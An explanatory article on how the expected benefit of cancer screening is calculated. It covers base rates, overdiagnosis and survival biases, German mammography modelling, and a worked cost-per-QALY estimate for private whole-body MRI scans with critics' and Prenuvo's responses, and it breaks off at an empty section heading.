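# Expected-value reasoning about cancer screening and what patients actually do

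## How the expected benefit of a screening test is calculated

Cancer screening means testing people who have no symptoms in order to find disease early. Tests include mammography (an X-ray of the breasts), colonoscopy (a camera passed through the large bowel), CT scans of smokers' lungs, and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, or PSA, a protein whose level often rises with prostate cancer. In the United States in 2018, about 65% of eligible people kept up with bowel cancer screening, 73% with breast screening and 81% with cervical screening, according to *The aggregate value of cancer screenings in the United States* (2023).

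Almost everyone who takes a cancer screening test is well and would have stayed free of that cancer without the test. A few live years longer because of it, and some get a scare or treatment they did not need. Economists and epidemiologists calculate the test's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. The result often favours the test by a wide margin, yet many people who would accept the calculation never book an appointment, while others pay privately for scans with little evidence behind them. Whether either group is making a mistake depends partly on which outcomes the calculation includes and what values and probabilities it uses for them.

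### The sum, with invented numbers

Benefits and harms need a common unit. A life-year is one year of life for one person. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year weighted by its quality, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death, so that ten years at 0.8 count as 8 QALYs. In those units the formula is:

*expected net benefit = (chance of benefiting × years gained) − (chance of each harm × size of that harm, added over all the harms) − time and money*

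Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test once. The figures here are invented for easy arithmetic. Of the 10,000, 1% have cancer; this share is the base rate. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the people who have cancer, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it clears 95% of the people who do not. It wrongly flags the other 5% of people without cancer, and these results are called false positives.

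| | Alarm | Clear result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 people who test positive, 80 have cancer, or 14%. This is much lower than the test's accuracy figures of 80% and 95% might suggest, because healthy people outnumber those with cancer by 99 to 1. About 1 in 470 people who test negative also have cancer.

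Two examples from the philosopher Plutynski's *Ethical Issues in Cancer Screening and Prevention* (2012) show how much the reliability of a positive result depends on the base rate. Both use a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 5% of 10,000 people have the disease, the test produces 475 true positives and 475 false positives, so a positive result is right half the time. If only 0.05% have it, there are about 5 true positives and 500 false positives, so a positive result is right about once in 101 times. This is why a test that makes sense for people of sixty, or for heavy smokers, can be a poor choice for people of thirty.

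Not everyone whose cancer is found benefits from the discovery. Suppose that 20 of the 80 people with true alarms live 8 years longer because doctors treated them sooner. Another 16 have a real cancer that would never have caused trouble in their lifetime, so they go through treatment without benefit. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. Early discovery doesn't change how long the remaining 44 live. Treatment would have cured some of them just as well after symptoms appeared, and it cannot save the others even when it starts early.

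The 20 people who benefit gain a total of 160 life-years. That averages 5.8 days per person across all 10,000, although 9,980 of them gain nothing. The next step is to subtract the harms, which are 0.01 QALY for each false alarm and 1 QALY for each overdiagnosed person.

| | People | QALYs each | Total QALYs | Days per person tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 20 | +8 | +160 | +5.8 |
| False alarm | 495 | −0.01 | −5 | −0.2 |
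| Overdiagnosis | 16 | −1 | −16 | −0.6 |
| Net | | | +139 | +5.1 |

The last things to account for are time and money. The journey, the wait and the test take three hours, which subtracts an eighth of a day from the total. Analysts usually weigh money against health by calculating a cost per life-year. *Cost-effectiveness of extending screening mammography guidelines to include women 40 to 49*, an older American modeling study, estimated that mammography between ages 50 and 69 added 12 days to the average woman's life at a cost of $704, or roughly $21,400 per life-year. At $100 a person, the invented test would cost about $7,200 per QALY.

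Some of these inputs affect the result much more than others. The table counts each gained year as a year in full health, which is generous because the extra years come late in life. Weighting those years at 0.8 lowers the net benefit from 5.1 days to 3.9. False alarms barely change the total, even though they are by far the most common harm. Overdiagnosis can change it a great deal, and nobody knows its size well. *Effects of low-dose computed tomography on lung cancer screening* lists estimates from three trials of CT lung screening: zero in an Italian trial, 18.5% in an American one and 67.2% in a Danish one, though their definitions differed. The invented example uses 20% (16 in 80). At 67%, the net benefit drops to 3.7 days, and if each overdiagnosed person also loses 3 QALYs instead of 1, the test does slightly more harm than good.

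### Relative and absolute reductions

The same result can sound impressive or trivial depending on how it is expressed. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 people would die of the cancer without the test, and 30 would die of it with the test. The relative risk reduction is the decrease divided by the original risk, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The absolute risk reduction is the difference between the two risks, 0.5% minus 0.3%, or 0.2 percentage points. The reciprocal of the absolute risk reduction is the number needed to invite, which is the number of people who must be offered a test for one to avoid the outcome. In this example, where everyone accepts the offer, it is 1 divided by 0.002, or 500.

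Plutynski cites an estimate that 20 years of regular mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer from 14 per 1,000 women to 9.1. That is an absolute reduction of 0.49 percentage points and a relative reduction of more than a third. Brochures that promote mammography tend to print the relative figure if they print any. By Plutynski's account, the ethicists Schwartz and Meslin defended this practice because it encourages women to attend. Plutynski objects that it slides into paternalism, especially where the benefit is small and the harms are considerable. The objection is particularly strong for expected-value reasoning, which requires the absolute figure. A patient who has only the relative figure cannot calculate the expected benefit, because a 40% reduction lowers a risk of 5 in 1,000 by 2 in 1,000 but a risk of 5 in 100,000 by only 2 in 100,000.

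### A sum for real mammograms

*Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography* (Sroczynski, Hallsson and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected benefit of screening in Germany, which has invited women aged 50 to 69 to a mammogram every two years since 2005. The model starts with a group of healthy women and moves them, one year at a time, between states of health: no disease, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, undetected cancer at stages I to IV, diagnosed cancer, and death. Each move has a yearly probability, which the researchers set so that the model reproduced German cancer statistics from before the programme began. A mammogram adds a chance of moving from "undetected" to "diagnosed" at an earlier stage, when survival is better. The benefit is the number of years the women live with screening minus the number they live without it.

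Sroczynski and colleagues modeled screening every two years from age 50 to 69 and found that it added 22.4 life-years per 100 women, which is 82 days per woman or about 9 days per mammogram. A woman's lifetime risk of dying of breast cancer fell from 4.27% to 3.05%, or one fewer death for every 81 women screened. Every 100 women had 903 mammograms and 87 false positives, and 6.3% of the women were overdiagnosed, about five for each death prevented. The researchers consider the overdiagnosis figure the least certain of their results, and they assumed that every woman attends every appointment.

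In QALYs, the gain falls from 22.4 to 12.5 per 100 women, or 46 days each. Part of the drop comes from counting years in old age at less than full value, and part comes from deductions for the tests themselves. The researchers deducted 0.01 QALY for a positive result, reasoning that quality of life falls by about a tenth for five weeks. They also deducted 0.0075 QALY, nearly three days of healthy life, for every mammogram, whatever its result. Over 903 mammograms, that adds up to almost 7 QALYs, compared with about 1 for all the positive results. A woman who finds mammograms merely tedious should therefore estimate her own expected gain at well above 46 days. How to set such weights is contested, especially in prostate screening.

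The deductions can also change which programme looks best. The most intensive schedule in the comparison, yearly from 45 to 49 and then every two years up to 79, produced the most life-years, 32.4 per 100 women. Screening every two years from 45 to 74 produced fewer life-years, 30.0, but more QALYs, 16.0 against 15.2. Sroczynski and colleagues also kept harms and benefits separate by reporting how many extra mammograms are needed to gain one extra life-year. Starting at 45 instead of 50 takes 47 extra mammograms per life-year gained. They leave each woman to decide whether that is acceptable, and note that no one has measured what German women would accept.

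The model uses a 36% higher risk of dying for women whose cancers were found through symptoms than for women whose cancers were found by mammogram, based on data from three large screening studies. This figure is questionable because some of the gap may reflect the kind of tumour that mammograms tend to catch rather than a benefit of screening.

### Why survival after diagnosis misleads

How long people live after diagnosis does not show whether a screening test works, although it is the obvious measure. Patients whose cancer was found by a test nearly always live longer after diagnosis than those who went to a doctor with symptoms, and they would do so even if the test were useless.

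A man who is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67, after it causes a cough, and dies of it at 70 survives three years from diagnosis. If a scan had found the tumour at 63 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but his survival would have been seven years. If every patient were like him, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without anyone living longer. Earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even when it doesn't delay death, an effect called lead-time bias.

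Length bias arises because tumours grow at different speeds. Suppose ten fast tumours and ten slow ones arise in a town each year. A fast tumour is visible on a scan for six months before it causes symptoms, and a slow one for four years. On any given day about 5 fast tumours and 40 slow ones are detectable, so a single round of scans catches eight slow tumours for each fast one, even though the two arise equally often. People also tend to survive slow tumours, so screening looks successful, while the fast tumours turn up between rounds, among patients with symptoms. *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* rightly describes overdiagnosis as the extreme form of this bias. A tumour so slow that it would never have been noticed without screening does not kill the patient, so every one that a test finds improves the test's apparent record.

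Programmes in Japan and Quebec that screened for neuroblastoma, a cancer of early childhood, found tumours in apparently healthy children, but deaths from the disease did not fall. *Cancer Screening*, an archived page of the US National Cancer Institute, treats this as strong evidence that some of those tumours would never have caused illness. It credits the Quebec project with sparing thousands of children needless harm by testing the screening before health services adopted it.

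People who choose to be screened are often healthier to begin with than people who do not, and would live longer even without screening, according to *What is confirmed in colorectal cancer screening?* (2025). This also biases comparisons between the two groups, and counting deaths instead of survival times does not remove the bias.

A randomised trial deals with all of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to an offer of screening or to ordinary care, and count deaths in each whole group from the day of assignment. Starting the count at assignment removes the effect of lead time. Random assignment gives both groups the same mixture of fast and slow tumours and of careful and careless people. Overdiagnosis raises the number of diagnoses in the screened group but cannot lower its number of deaths.

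Such trials have to be enormous because the differences they look for are small, like that between 50 and 30 deaths among 10,000 people in the invented group. They also end too soon to measure the years gained over a lifetime, which the formula needs. *Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests* (Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues, 2023) pooled trials with a typical follow-up of 10 to 15 years. The mammography trials dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and treatment has changed since. A lifetime estimate therefore has to extrapolate from trial results with a model. Bretthauer and colleagues distrust that step and prefer to count only observed time, including deaths from every cause, but other researchers dispute this choice. Some extrapolation is hard to avoid for someone deciding about a test at 50, because most of the years at stake come after any trial has ended. The assumed fall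 in deaths should still come from a randomised comparison rather than from survival figures.

### A large benefit made of small ones

Even a good test has a small average benefit, partly because any one cancer kills a minority of people, mostly late in life. *An Analysis of Mass Screening Strategies Using a Mathematical Model* (2015) gives an upper limit on the benefit of breast screening. If no woman died of breast cancer, the average woman would live 157 days longer in Japan and 408 days longer in the United States. In the invented example, saving all 50 people who would have died, and giving each of them 8 more years, would lengthen the average life by only 15 days.

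Such averages become very large when multiplied by a population. *The aggregate value of cancer screenings in the United States* estimates that if every eligible American had followed the official recommendations for four cancers since they were first issued, the gain would have been between 15.5 and 21.3 million life-years, more than half of it from cervical screening. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox, which Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes as a policy that is "brilliant for the population" but of marginal use to any individual in it. The arithmetic is consistent, because the 139 QALYs a health minister counts in total are the same gain as the five days each patient can expect on average.

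Rose drew two conclusions. He expected persuasion to work poorly, because people act mostly for substantial, immediate rewards, and their health next year will be much the same whether or not they follow the advice. He also argued that a small harm can cancel a small benefit. His example was clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved in a World Health Organization trial, although its fatal complications occurred in only about one person in 1,000 a year. If the invented test, or the procedures that follow a positive result, took 8 years of life from one in every 1,000 people tested, half of the 160 life-years gained would be lost.

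Wright and Weinstein (1998), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, provided a scale for judging whether a gain of five days is small. They collected the gains in life expectancy that 83 published sources reported for medical interventions, and grouped them by the kind of person who received each one. Preventive measures added between less than a month and slightly more than a year for people at average risk, and could add five years or more for people at especially high risk. Treatments for people already ill added from several months, for procedures that reopen blocked heart arteries, to nine years, for chemotherapy in advanced testicular cancer. Wright and Weinstein concluded that a gain of a month from prevention is large for people at average risk, and a gain of a year is large for people at elevated risk.

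By that standard, the German mammography programme does well at 82 days. The invented test's gain is modest, but it comes from a single test, while the German women attend about nine times. The scale only compares a gain with those from other preventive measures, so it can show that a test is good by the standards of prevention but not that it is worth a particular person's time.

An average also doesn't show how the gain is distributed, which people may care about. Finegold, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution of lifespan gain from primary prevention intervention*, worked out the distribution for a daily drug, such as a statin, that cuts deaths from heart disease and stroke by 30%. They explain their method with dice. A person throws two dice every day and dies on the first day that either shows a six. The same throws are then scored under a gentler rule, in which only a double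 six kills. The difference between the two lifespans is that person's gain from the gentler rule, with luck held fixed. Repeating this for thousands of simulated men aged 50 at average risk, with actual British death rates in place of the dice, gave a mean gain of 7 months. But 93% of the men gained nothing, and the other 7% gained 99 months on average. Nothing about the men at the outset distinguished the two groups.

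Finegold and colleagues then stopped 396 people in the streets of three British cities and offered them an imaginary choice between a certain extra year of healthy life and a chance of ten extra years. The chance varied at random from 2% to 50%. A person who maximised expected life-years would refuse the gamble below 10% and take it above, but many people did not follow this rule. A third of those offered a 2% chance of ten years preferred it to the certain year, although it is worth only a fifth as much on average. Many of those offered a 20% or even a 50% chance took the certain year, giving up one to four years on average. These were quick answers about an imaginary treatment, and some respondents may have misjudged the odds. Others may have wanted something that an average does not measure, such as certainty or a chance of a much longer life. A leaflet could describe the benefit of the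 invented test as 5.8 extra days or as a 1-in-500 chance of 8 extra years, and people could reasonably respond differently to the two descriptions even though their expected value is the same.

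## A whole-body MRI scan, calculated step by step

Magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI, uses magnets and radio waves rather than X-rays to make pictures of the inside of the body. Doctors usually order it for one part of the body, to explain a symptom. Since 2018 private companies have also sold scans from the head to the middle of the thigh to people who feel well. More than 100,000 people have had one. The American chain SimonMed charges from about $1,299 and Prenuvo, the market leader, charges $2,499, according to MedCity News' *Researchers Say Whole-Body MRI Companies Are Inflating the Scans' Medical Benefits* (2026). Buyers pay for the scan themselves, because no major medical society recommends it for healthy people and insurers don't have to cover it.

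In *Should People Avoid Whole-Body Screening Info?*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimated what a whole-body MRI scan is worth. He wanted to know why medical experts advise against a test that can find cancer early. He gathered most of his inputs from published studies with the help of an AI research tool, and he asks readers to trust them only as rough orders of magnitude. He shows every step, so readers can change an input and recalculate the result.

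### From 1,000 scans to a price per QALY

Alexander imagines 1,000 seemingly healthy people who each have one scan. The scans look fine for 680 people. Another 300 scans show something mildly worrying, and those people go on to specialists, further tests or a repeat scan some months later. The last 20 scans show something alarming, and doctors take a tissue sample (a biopsy) straight away.

Ten of those 20 turn out to have a serious disease, which Alexander treats as cancer for simplicity. Finding it early gives 4 of the ten a longer and healthier life. The other 6 have a tumour too slow-growing to matter, one too aggressive to cure, or one that ordinary care would have found soon afterwards. Among the 300 people in follow-up, doctors eventually find a dangerous condition in time to help another 4. The 8 people who benefit gain 4 QALYs each, or 32 in total.

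The costs fall on many more people:

| | People | Money each | Hours each | QALYs lost each | Total money | Total hours | Total QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1,000 | $2,000 | 3 | 0 | $2.0 million | 3,000 | 0 |
| Follow-up | 300 | $2,000 | 10 | 0.015 | $0.6 million | 3,000 | 4.5 |
| Biopsy | 20 | $5,000 | 10 | 0.05 | $0.1 million | 200 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | | $2.7 million | 6,200 | 5.5 |

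Anxiety makes up 0.01 of the QALYs lost at each follow-up and each biopsy, and side effects and complications make up the rest. Alexander counts no QALY loss from treating the cancers, because those patients would have needed treatment later anyway, and probably harsher treatment.

We also need to convert the hours to QALYs. A year has 8,760 hours, but people spend perhaps half of them asleep or at dull work, so 6,200 good hours are worth about 1.4 QALYs. Subtracting 5.5 QALYs for the harm and 1.4 for the time from 32 leaves 25.1, and $2.7 million divided by 25.1 is about $108,000 per QALY. Alexander uses rounder figures, 5 QALYs for the harm and 2 for the time, and gets the same price.

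A cost-effectiveness threshold is the most that a health system should pay for a year of healthy life, given what else the money could buy. American health economists usually set it at $100,000 per QALY, though some use $150,000. Whole-body MRI's cost per QALY is close to the American threshold but far above the British one. *Benefit, Harm, and Cost-effectiveness Associated With Magnetic Resonance Imaging Before Biopsy*, a study of prostate screening, used British thresholds of £20,000 and £30,000, then worth about $26,000 and $39,000.

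Such thresholds are meant to guide spending from a shared budget, and a private buyer doesn't have to adopt either of them. By Alexander's calculation, the buyer gets an average of nine days of healthy life for $2,700, or about $300 a day.

### A buyer who can ignore the price

Alexander then repeats the calculation for someone so rich that $2,700 means nothing. This buyer has a 1-in-125 chance of gaining 4 QALYs, an average gain of 0.032 QALYs, which Alexander rounds to 0.03. Follow-up and biopsies cause an average harm of about 0.006 QALYs. That leaves 0.024 QALYs, or 210 hours of life, in exchange for an average of 6.2 hours of scans and appointments. Without the rounding, the net gain is 0.0265 QALYs, or 232 hours. Even if only half of the 210 hours are good ones, the buyer still gets 105 good hours for about 6 hours of time spent.

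This surprised Alexander, because critics of the scan usually play down its price and stress the anxiety and needless procedures. With his inputs, those harms cancel only about a sixth of the benefit, and nearly all of the remaining downside is financial. But he is uneasy about trading hours in this way, because the same logic would justify 899 hours of scans for a 5% chance of four extra years.

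A rich buyer can also ignore the scan's effects on other people. Insurers usually cover the follow-up after a privately bought scan, which comes to $700 per person scanned in Alexander's figures. Radiologists and other doctors who spoke to MedCity News also worried about healthy customers taking appointments from people who are ill.

Another blogger found 0.025 QALYs hard to picture, so Entropic Thoughts' *A full body MRI earns you a year of smoking* converts it into micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. People who assess global health programmes often count 27 QALYs as one life saved, so one QALY equals a million divided by 27, or about 37,000 micromorts, and the scan is worth about 926. That is roughly the risk of smoking for a year, riding 10,000 km on a motorcycle or making two base jumps (parachute jumps from cliffs or buildings). On this view, people should go to as much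 trouble to get scanned as they would to avoid the danger of two base jumps. The blogger thinks 30,000 micromorts per QALY may suit rich countries better, which would lower the scan's value to 750 micromorts.

The conversion excludes the price, which for most people decides whether to get the scan. At $100,000 per QALY, the scan's $2,700 price is equivalent to 0.027 QALYs, or 1,000 micromorts. Someone who valued healthy years at that rate would pay slightly more for the scan than its benefit is worth.

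### Where the inputs come from

*Whole-body magnetic resonance imaging (WB-MRI) for cancer screening in asymptomatic subjects* (Zugni, Padhani and colleagues, 2020) pooled 12 studies with 6,214 scans of people without symptoms. About 94% of the people had some abnormality, and 999 of 3,331 (30%) had one that needed further investigation, which matches the 300 people in follow-up. Radiologists suspected cancer in 93 of 5,233 people (1.8%), and laboratories confirmed it in 41 of 3,692 (1.1%). These two rates are close to Alexander's 20 biopsies and 10 serious diseases per 1,000. The denominators differ because few studies reported all of these numbers.

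Of the 999 people behind the 30% figure, 787 belonged to a single project, the Study of Health in Pomerania (SHIP), which examines a sample of the general population in north-eastern Germany. *The effects of incidental findings from whole-body MRI* (Richter, Sierocinski and colleagues, 2020) later reported on 3,371 people scanned in SHIP, of whom 1,022 (30.3%) learned of a finding. The two papers report similar rates partly because they describe many of the same people.

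Richter and colleagues also counted biopsies in the two years before and after the examination. Among people who had learned of an MRI finding, biopsies that found no tumour rose from 97 to 169, and biopsies that found cancer rose from 18 to 40. The increase was about three biopsies that found no tumour for every one that found cancer, a worse ratio than Alexander's one to one. Some of both increases would have happened without the scan, since the participants were two years older and many had also received abnormal blood or urine results.

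Later studies have found more cancer and, in one case, less need for follow-up. A 2025 review by Martins da Fonseca and colleagues, summarised for family doctors in CFPCLearn's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening*, covered about 9,000 people. The review found confirmed cancer in 1.6% of them and findings that needed more tests in 12%. If only 120 people in 1,000 needed follow-up and the same 8 benefited, the cost would fall from $108,000 to about $83,000 per QALY. But fewer follow-ups might also mean fewer cancers found. In Prenuvo's own group of 1,011 people, 2.2% had confirmed cancer, and half of the biopsies found cancer.

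SHIP also provides the evidence on worry. In *Psychosocial consequences and severity of disclosed incidental findings from whole-body MRI* (2012), 116 of the 405 people who had received a notification (29%) reported moderate to severe distress. Yet 96% were very satisfied with the examination. Zugni and colleagues describe a later survey that compared 2,188 scanned people with 2,232 unscanned people after two and a half years and found no significant difference in quality of life or depressive symptoms. Alexander's deduction for anxiety, 0.01 QALY or nearly four days of healthy life, seems reasonable as an average for temporary distress.

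Alexander's estimate of $700 per person for follow-up costs may be too high. *Effects of whole-body MRI on outpatient health service costs* (Schmidt, Sierocinski and colleagues, 2022) compared insurance claims for scanned and unscanned SHIP participants over two years, and found that the scanned group cost €295 more per person. However, German prices are lower than American ones, and the figure leaves out hospital stays.

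### The input with no trial behind it

None of these studies shows how many of the people with cancer lived longer because of the scan. No randomised trial has compared people who had whole-body MRI with people who did not, and CFPCLearn found no data on deaths. Alexander's figure of 8 beneficiaries per 1,000 is therefore a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows the answer for different values of that figure, with every other input held fixed.

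| People who benefit, per 1,000 | Net QALYs | Cost per QALY | Net gain per person if money is no object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 41.1 | $66,000 | 15 days |
| 8 | 25.1 | $108,000 | 9 days |
| 6 | 17.1 | $158,000 | 6 days |
| 4 | 9.1 | $297,000 | 3 days |
| 2 | 1.1 | $2.5 million | less than half a day |

Halving the number of beneficiaries nearly triples the price per QALY gained, because the harms and the bills stay the same while the benefit shrinks. If money is ignored, the scan breaks even at about 1.7 beneficiaries per 1,000, where the benefit equals the 5.5 QALYs of harm plus the 1.4 QALYs of lost time. Below that rate, even a free scan would cause a net loss of QALYs.

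Eight per 1,000 looks optimistic compared with the number of cancers that scans find. If laboratories confirm 11 cancers per 1,000, as in Zugni's review, nearly three quarters of those patients would have to live longer because of the scan. The share would be half at the later review's rate of 16 per 1,000, and just over a third at Prenuvo's rate of 22.

In *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program*, the radiologists Kierans, Hentel and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from the $100,000 threshold to calculate how many people would have to benefit from the scan. They work at Weill Cornell, a New York medical school that sells it. They assumed that the scan costs $1,000, that follow-up costs $300 per person, and that each patient whose cancer doctors catch at an earlier stage gains 3.83 QALYs. On those assumptions, about 3.3 people per 1,000 would have to benefit.

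That threshold is much lower than the one Alexander's inputs imply, which is between 8 and 9 people per 1,000. Much of the difference comes from the price, and some comes from the harms and the patients' time, which Kierans and colleagues did not subtract. With their prices and Alexander's deductions for harms and time, 5 people per 1,000 would have to benefit.

Kierans and colleagues also calculated that, to be good value, the scan would need to find 6.3 cancers per 1,000 if half of the patients gained from early discovery, and 11.7 if a quarter did. (Their article prints these figures the wrong way round.) Actual detection rates are at or above the higher figure, so on their assumptions the scan is good value if roughly a quarter of the patients gain. But they say the true share is unknown. They also suspect that their estimate overstates the benefit of MRI, because it comes from a study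 of cancer blood tests, and a tumour large enough to see on a scan may already be at a later stage.

The price of the scan is easier to change. Alexander wrote his post after the AI company Midjourney announced a whole-body ultrasound scanner. Midjourney claims the scanner will cost less than MRI. Alexander thinks this depends on optimistic assumptions, and he expects the scanner to find only about half as many cancers. If that meant 4 people benefited, with as many false alarms as MRI produces, the net gain would be 9.1 QALYs, worth $910,000 at the $100,000 threshold. Follow-up and biopsies would cost $700,000, leaving $210,000 for the scans, or about $210 each.

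### What else could move the result

Alexander lists ten reasons to distrust his own calculation. The most serious ones are about treatment. He assumes that doctors can always tell which cancers to leave alone, and that patients with harmless ones accept the news calmly. In practice doctors sometimes can't tell, and some frightened patients will keep looking until they find a surgeon willing to operate. Treating only the most obviously dangerous tumours would avoid some unnecessary treatment, but would also miss some people whom early treatment could have saved.

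Suppose that 3 of the 6 patients whom early discovery does not help have a harmless cancer, receive treatment for it, and lose 1 QALY each. The cost per QALY then rises from $108,000 to $122,000. If those 3 patients, out of 1,000 scanned, lose 3 QALYs each, as someone might after losing a kidney and suffering complications, the cost rises to about $168,000 per QALY, which exceeds the more generous American threshold.

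Repeat scans are worse value than first ones because a second scan a year later costs the same but can find only what is new, not everything that has built up over a lifetime. Nobody has measured the difference. If the second scan helped 2 people in 1,000 and led to half as much follow-up and half as many biopsies as the first, it would cost around $560,000 per QALY. Many customers come back every year, and Prenuvo now sells subscriptions.

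The typical participant in the studies was in their early fifties. A younger buyer is less likely to have cancer and so has less to gain. People who sign up for scans may also be unusually careful about their health, which would lower the yield, or may have a private worry that brought them in, which would raise it.

Alexander's calculation covers only cancer, so it leaves out the benefit of finding other diseases, such as a bulging artery in the brain. It also leaves out false alarms about those diseases.

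He concludes that the scan's true value could be anywhere from excellent to terrible, and that past estimates of this kind have usually proved too optimistic once trial results came in. He thinks there is a case that the scan is mildly worthwhile for a rich, calm buyer, but he suspects that more people think they fit that description than actually do.

### The case against, and Prenuvo's reply

In May 2026, the radiologists Matthew Davenport and Scott Reeder advised the public against whole-body MRI scans in a *JAMA* editorial. They argued that when the chance of important disease is low enough, screening hurts more people than it helps, which is why nobody screens healthy 20-year-olds for colon cancer. Whole-body MRI finds cancer in one or two adults in 100, and they expect most of those cancers to be either low-risk or too advanced to cure, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists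 speak out against whole-body MRI screening in prominent editorial*. They say useful screening must find disease "within a window in which early intervention creates a better outcome," as quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *'Buyer beware' of whole-body MRI scans, cautions Scott Reeder in prominent op-ed*.

Their evidence comes from screening for single cancers. When South Korea screened healthy people's thyroid glands with ultrasound, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold. Tens of thousands of people had complications from surgery, and deaths from the disease did not fall. Davenport also cites a study of ovarian screening, described in Page's *Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans*. Doctors diagnosed ovarian cancer in 212 screened women, more than 1,000 women had unnecessary surgery, and screening did not reduce deaths.

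Two years earlier, the oncologist Vinay Prasad had gone further, writing in *Why you should NOT get a whole body MRI* that he would refuse the scan even if it and all the follow-up were free. He argues that three kinds of tumour can look identical under a microscope: those that would never cause trouble, those that have already spread to other organs, and those that early removal would cure. Doctors therefore treat all three alike, and needless treatment shortens some lives. Prasad suspects that MRI mostly finds the harmless kind, because it scans organs such as the kidneys, thyroid and adrenal glands, where many tumours grow slowly.

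The yield studies partly support this, since prostate and kidney cancers are among the most common discoveries. Prasad also notes that in the PSA trials with favourable results, doctors had to treat more than 20 men for each death they prevented. If whole-body MRI did no better, finding 16 cancers per 1,000 scans would save fewer than one life, well below the break-even point of 1.7. The comparison is probably too harsh, because prostate cancer grows unusually slowly and the scan finds other kinds too. But it shows that the number of beneficiaries could fall far below 8 without contradicting anything known about MRI.

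Patel, Brook and Durand, who all work for Prenuvo and hold stock options or shares in it, replied in June in *Evaluating Whole-Body MRI Screening on Its Own Merits* (2026). They object that Davenport and Reeder judged a scan of many organs by the failures of single-organ tests. They argue that many of the scan's findings, such as fatty liver, aneurysms and fibroids, are not cancer, and some are common in middle age, so a low base rate of cancer is a poor guide to how often the scan finds something useful. They add that direct evidence of harm from whole-body MRI remains limited and that critics should not substitute speculation for it.

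The first objection is partly right. A search for several diseases can be worth more than a search for one, and Alexander's calculation leaves the others out. But finding fatty liver has value only if it leads the patient to do something that improves their health and that they would not have done otherwise, and Patel and colleagues give no figures for that. Their point about harm is weaker. The SHIP studies measured extra biopsies, extra costs and distress after whole-body scans, and Patel and colleagues also use SHIP data in their letter for how often scans find something. There is, however, little evidence of lasting harm.

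*Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI* (Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides, 2025), an earlier letter by Prenuvo staff, compared detection rates. Mammography finds cancer in 0.4% to 0.5% of screens and lung CT in about 0.8% to 1.1%, against 1.6% to 2.2% for whole-body MRI. The letter also reported that 64% of the cancers in the staff's own group had not spread. These figures show that the scan finds cancer, often while it is still confined to one place, but harmless tumours also stay in one place. South Korea's thyroid programme also found many cancers. No trial of whole-body MRI has counted deaths, as trials of mammography and lung CT have.

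### Why nobody has run the trial

Otis Brawley, an oncologist at Johns Hopkins University, told MedCity News that the trial would need 50,000 to 150,000 people and 10 to 30 years. Prasad proposes 250,000 people, half of them scanned, with deaths from any cause as the outcome. A radiologist in Weill Cornell's programme said in RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks* that it lacks the means to do even 10,000 scans. The programme had scanned about 160 patients in its first 18 months.

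Davenport thinks the companies have little reason to pay for a trial. If it showed that the scan worked, insurers would have to cover the scan and the price would collapse, and if it showed that the scan didn't work, nobody would buy it. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician at Brown University, wants the US National Institutes of Health to fund the research instead.

Prenuvo says it has published 50 papers, none of them a randomised trial that measures deaths. It is also tracking up to 10,000 customers for ten years in a project called Hercules, which should give better figures for false alarms, biopsies and the stage at which doctors find each cancer. But the project has no randomly assigned group of unscanned people for comparison, so it can't show how many customers with cancer lived longer because they bought a scan.

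## How many hours of testing a small chance of extra years is worth

A thought experiment in the Astral Codex Ten post makes Scott Alexander uneasy about trading hours for a chance of extra life. He imagines a procedure with a 5% chance of catching a disease that would otherwise take four years off the patient's life. The average gain is 0.2 years, or 1,752 hours. Counting half of them as good hours, as in the MRI calculation, leaves 876. Alexander rounds this to 900 and concludes that a rational person should be willing to spend 899 hours having scans.

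At one hour every weekday, 899 hours takes nearly three and a half years (Alexander says three). He thinks we would call anyone who did this "an insane hypochondriac". He also points out that only about half of people go for regular checkups, which take an hour a year and, he guesses, do nearly as much good. He adds that most people won't spend an hour a day exercising or cooking healthy food.

So either the calculation uses the wrong value for an hour, or ordinary people misjudge what their hours are worth. Alexander leans, with some hesitation, towards the second explanation. He sees no sense in talking someone out of a worthwhile scan by pointing to other worthwhile things they neglect. "You're not doing those other good things because you're an idiot," he writes, and if the same foolishness makes a person delighted to have an MRI, he thinks they should get one. Still, his qualified case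 for the scan applies only to buyers who accept "rational over intuitive models of the value of time".

The example is a weaker test of the calculation than it seems, because Alexander set the testing time at the point where the trade stops being worthwhile. If 100 people each spend 899 hours on testing, five of them gain 17,520 good hours each, or 87,600 in total, while the group spends 89,900. Without Alexander's rounding, the group comes out slightly behind, so someone who declines loses nothing on average. A one-hour test with the same benefit would return an average of 876 hours. An objection that halves the benefit is therefore enough to defeat the case for 899 hours of testing, but the case for a one-hour test fails only if the benefit is several hundred times smaller.

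The word "hypochondriac" also brings to mind someone who gets scanned every day, which would be a waste of time because repeat scans find only what is new. Alexander's example excludes this case, since all 899 hours are needed for a single result.

### Extra years that come decades later

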